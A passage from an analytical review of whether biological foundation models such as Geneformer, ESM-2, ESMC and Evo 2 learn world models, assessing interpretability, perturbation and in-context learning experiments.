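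Their orbits were simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they chose the changes knowing which law they wanted the network to find. Even so, the result weakens the case against prediction as a route to world models. Networks trained on the same objective learned different internal accounts depending on how the data were encoded and how much of the past they could use. Accurate predictions alone therefore do not show which account a network has learned.

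Another reply is that fine-tuning may damage the concepts it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this claim in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". If so, the orbit model might have contained more physics before Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since networks trained on short lines still scored well on the inductive bias probe, but the orbit model may have been less robust.

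These experiments carry over to biology only by analogy. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 amino acids, so a biological model does not have to learn the order of thousands of bins. But Evo 2's long context may let it continue familiar patterns without modeling what produces them. Biology also has no single law like Newton's to check a model against, so researchers have to use partial knowledge, such as which genes control which others.

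### Gene activity and gene regulation

Cells control their genes partly with transcription factors, proteins that turn genes up or down. If two genes are often active together, one may control the other, or a third may control both. A model that has learned only which genes are active together can predict much about a normal cell. To predict what happens when a gene is switched off, it must also have learned which genes control which.

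Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for both kinds of knowledge in Geneformer and scGPT. Each model was trained on the gene activity of roughly 30 million cells. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, using cells from a human leukaemia line, and counted 82,525 active features. For each feature, he compared the 20 genes that activated it most with five databases of known biology. About 52% of the features had at least one significant match, for example with DNA replication or immune signalling. In scGPT, 31% of 24,527 features had such a match.

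The total of 82,525 features mostly reflects the size chosen for the SAEs. Each SAE could have up to 4,608 features, which makes 82,944 across 18 layers, and all but 419 were active. Each layer has its own 1,152 activations, so the ratio of features to dimensions within a layer is about 4, which Kendiukhov chose. He gets a ratio of more than 70 by describing the model as packing the concepts from all 18 layers into 1,152 dimensions. The same biological process can also have features in many layers.

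There is also some evidence of structure. Features that tended to be active together formed 141 groups across the layers, many with a recognisable theme such as metabolism or the cell cycle. These groups relate concepts to one another, but only by which ones occur together.

Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer uses the features. He took 50 features with many database matches at layer 11, set each to zero, and ran the rest of the model. For each feature, he divided the change in the output for genes that matched its label by the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and six of the 50 had ratios above 10. In scGPT the median was 0.98, meaning no specific effect. But the scGPT test was weak because Kendiukhov no longer had the original activity levels and entered the same value for every gene.

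The Geneformer result supports the claim that the model uses these concepts, though part of the effect may come from how the features were labelled. Kendiukhov labelled each feature by the genes that activate it most. Setting a feature to zero changes the activations only where the feature is active, so the largest changes should tend to fall on those same genes. Repeating the calculation with random groups of genes that activate the feature just as strongly would show how much of the effect reflects biology.

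The test for regulation used real experiments in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. It had three steps:

1. Run Geneformer on 20 cells for each of 100 such genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets.
2. Find the SAE features whose activity differs significantly from that in untreated cells.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether those features are linked to its known targets more often than expected by chance.

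Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or about 6%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

The SAE had been trained on only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of leukaemia, immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of successes rose from three to five, but none of the original three was among them. If the successes were real, some should have appeared with both SAEs. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the SAE. However, both SAEs had the same design, so the comparison does not rule out a weakness in the method.

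The test also has limited power. On average, fewer than three features responded to each gene, and the database of targets is incomplete. More importantly, Geneformer's input came from cells that had already changed. If turning down a transcription factor had lowered its targets' activity, features for those targets could have responded to that change in the input, even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. A more direct test would remove the transcription factor from the input of a normal cell, use Geneformer to predict the activity of the other genes, and compare the predictions with the results of the real experiment.

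The results still count against the fourth premise. Kendiukhov's earlier study of Geneformer's attention also found that it captured which genes are active together but added no information about which genes control others. Geneformer thus represents many biological concepts and some structure among them, but there is little evidence that together they describe how one gene affects another.

### Biohub's claim about proteins

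Biohub makes the most ambitious claim for a biological model. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that Biohub calls its system a world model and says it can compress years of protein research into hours or days. That speed would show that the system is useful, but not that it has a world model, since a large store of correlations could also be fast.

Biohub offers better evidence from the laboratory. Its researchers designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those derived from antibodies. One target was PD-L1, a protein that helps cancer cells evade the immune system. Binders for it restored signalling in immune cells, as approved drugs do. The successful designs were not very similar to sequences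 in public databases, so Biohub argues that the system was not retrieving known binders.

These predictions about new situations were confirmed by experiment, and they come closer than the other evidence to what the fourth premise requires. But they came from ESMFold2, which consists of ESMC and a second network that turns ESMC's embeddings into three-dimensional structures. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the developers kept ESMC frozen and trained the structure models on top of it. That further training used known structures, and some of the data came from AlphaFold2, according to Latent Space. ESMFold2 as a whole therefore had much broader training than ESMC, which was trained only on sequences. Running the same design procedure with an older language model, or with none, would show how much ESMC contributes.

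Such designs may not require knowledge of why proteins fold. A new protein can consist of familiar parts, so if ESMC has learned which short stretches of sequence tend to pair up, it could help build a new binder from known pairs.

### What ESM-2 stores

ESM-2 seems to work in roughly this way. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) considered three explanations for how it predicts structure. The model might have learned the physics of folding, it might look up the fold of a whole protein family, or it might look up pairs of short motifs that usually touch.

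They began with isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that lack part of the sequence. One isoform of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, is missing two helices that normally cover part of the interior. Without them, the water-repelling residues inside would be exposed, so the rest of the chain is unlikely to keep its usual shape. But ESMFold, which relies on ESM-2, predicted almost exactly that shape, deviating by an average of 0.81 ångströms (less than the width of an atom). Across 18 isoforms, ESMFold and two other structure predictors made similar errors, often with high confidence. The team had no measured structures for these isoforms, so it inferred the errors from what is known about folding.

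They then measured which residues ESM-2 links together. They changed each residue $i$ of a protein to each amino acid $a$ and recorded the effect on the model's score $f$ for every amino acid $b$ at every position $j$:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f\big(x \text{ with residue } i \text{ set to } a\big)_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}$$

For a protein of 100 residues, this takes 2,000 altered sequences and gives 4 million numbers. If changing residue 10 strongly affects ESM-2's predictions at residue 80, the two are linked in the model and probably touch in the folded protein. In a test on 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest long-range links were real contacts. A standard statistical model, fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives, reached 67%. ESM-2's links also resembled the statistical model's, and the resemblance grew with ESM-2's size before levelling off.

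Another experiment tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs in order to predict a contact. The team hid everything except two touching segments of 11 residues each, then gradually revealed the residues next to them. For segments close together in the sequence, revealing about 16 more residues beside each one recovered half of the contacts. For distant segments, it took 22 to 30. Revealing neighbouring residues was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. Recovery was often sudden. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 extra residues revealed on each side, but predicted the complete contact with 14.

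This is good evidence that ESM-2 recognises motifs and looks up how they pair. The team also shows that such a store would fit in the model. Suppose each residue touches four others, so that a protein of 256 residues has 512 contacts, and that each contact needs one number for each of the 400 possible pairs of amino acids. For 20,000 protein families, this comes to

$$20{,}000 \times 512 \times 400 \approx 4.1 \text{ billion}$$

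which is close to the 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 stops improving much. Storing every possible pair of positions would take 261 billion. Zhang and colleagues do not exclude the possibility that ESM-2 also knows some whole folds, but it does not need to recognise the whole fold to predict a contact.

Later work is divided. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* reports that the models' scores reflect epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the sequence, even though the models were not trained on measurements of it. This shows that the models do more than score each residue separately, but stored links between pairs of residues could also explain the result. *Protein Language Models Encode Evolutionary Grammar but Conflate Topological and Thermodynamic Phases* examines whether ESM-2 has learned physical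 principles or only evolutionary correlations, and its title indicates that it has mostly not learned the physical principles.

ESMC is newer than the model Zhang and colleagues studied, and Biohub reports that its larger versions capture long-range structure better. It may therefore have learned more than motif pairs. Biohub's binders cannot settle this, because physics and stored statistics can lead to the same design when a new protein is made of familiar motif pairs. The two should lead to different predictions for isoforms, so running ESMFold2 on the 18 isoforms and measuring the real structures of some of them would be a much better test of whether it has a world model of proteins.

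### A skill that has nothing to do with biology

A narrowly trained model can also acquire a general skill. A skill is something the model can do with its input, whereas a concept is information it holds about the input. One such skill is in-context learning, in which the model infers a rule from examples in the input and applies it to a new case without changing its parameters. People first studied in-context learning in language models, and some suspected that it depended on special properties of human language.

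Breslow and colleagues tested this suspicion with Evo 2. They used strings of eight bits and 100 rules that turn one string into another. Each rule applied one or two of 30 basic operations, such as reversing a string, shifting it or reporting whether most of its bits are 1. For each trial, they picked two DNA letters at random to stand for 0 and 1 and another to separate the examples.

Suppose the rule is to flip every bit, with A for 0, C for 1 and G as the separator. The string 01011100 becomes 10100011, so one example reads ACACCCAACACAAACCG. After some examples like this, Evo 2 receives a new string and must write the eight letters that follow. An answer counts only if all eight are right. Because the letters change from trial to trial, Evo 2 cannot have memorised what they stand for.

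The team gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of language models, with random digits in place of DNA letters. The largest Qwen3 and Evo 2 models took similar amounts of computing power to train. In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 64 examples to 128 helped about as much as going from one to two. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 were right more than 40% of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%.

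A baseline always gave the most common answer among the examples. Evo 2 did much worse than this baseline with one example but overtook it with more, while the baseline did not improve. Evo 2 was therefore using the new string and not just guessing a frequent answer.

The two families were good at different rules. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models with 128 examples.

| Rule | Evo 2 | Qwen3 |
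|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Flip every bit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flip every bit, then set the first four to 0 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Copy the last bit to every position, then shift right | 50% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only eight trials, so 62.5% means five correct answers. The comparison also depends on the format, since Qwen3 copies strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and colleagues say that their results do not show that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning.

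Some of the rules are easier than they seem. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of them. If the answer depends on just four bits, as in the third row, about eight of the examples contain the right answer, and a model can succeed by finding one and copying its answer. Flipping every bit is a better test because each string has a different answer, so none of the examples contains the right one. Copying a string also requires an answer that isn't in the examples, but DNA has many repeated stretches, so training would have rewarded Evo 2 for copying. To flip the bits, Evo 2 has to work out which two letters to exchange.

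The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to infer abstract rules from DNA alone, without human language. Breslow and colleagues also found that examples helped Evo 2 with a biological task, recognising the stretches of DNA where cells start to read a gene. But on the abstract rules, Evo 2 was wrong more often than right even with half of all possible strings as examples, and the version with 40 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 7 billion. The rules were also all short operations on bits, so the results do not show that Evo 2 can plan, reason in several steps or learn from another kind of data.

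The skill does not amount to a world model either, since flipping bits requires no knowledge of how biology works. An experiment could combine the skill with such knowledge by asking Evo 2 to infer a biological rule that no organism follows. Researchers could write artificial genomes in which a codon that normally stands for an amino acid marks the end of every protein. Unlike the ciliate code that Evo 2 recognises, this invented code would not be in its training data. If Evo 2 began to predict that proteins end at the new signal, and adjusted its other predictions about genes to match, it would be applying its knowledge of genes to a situation outside its training data.
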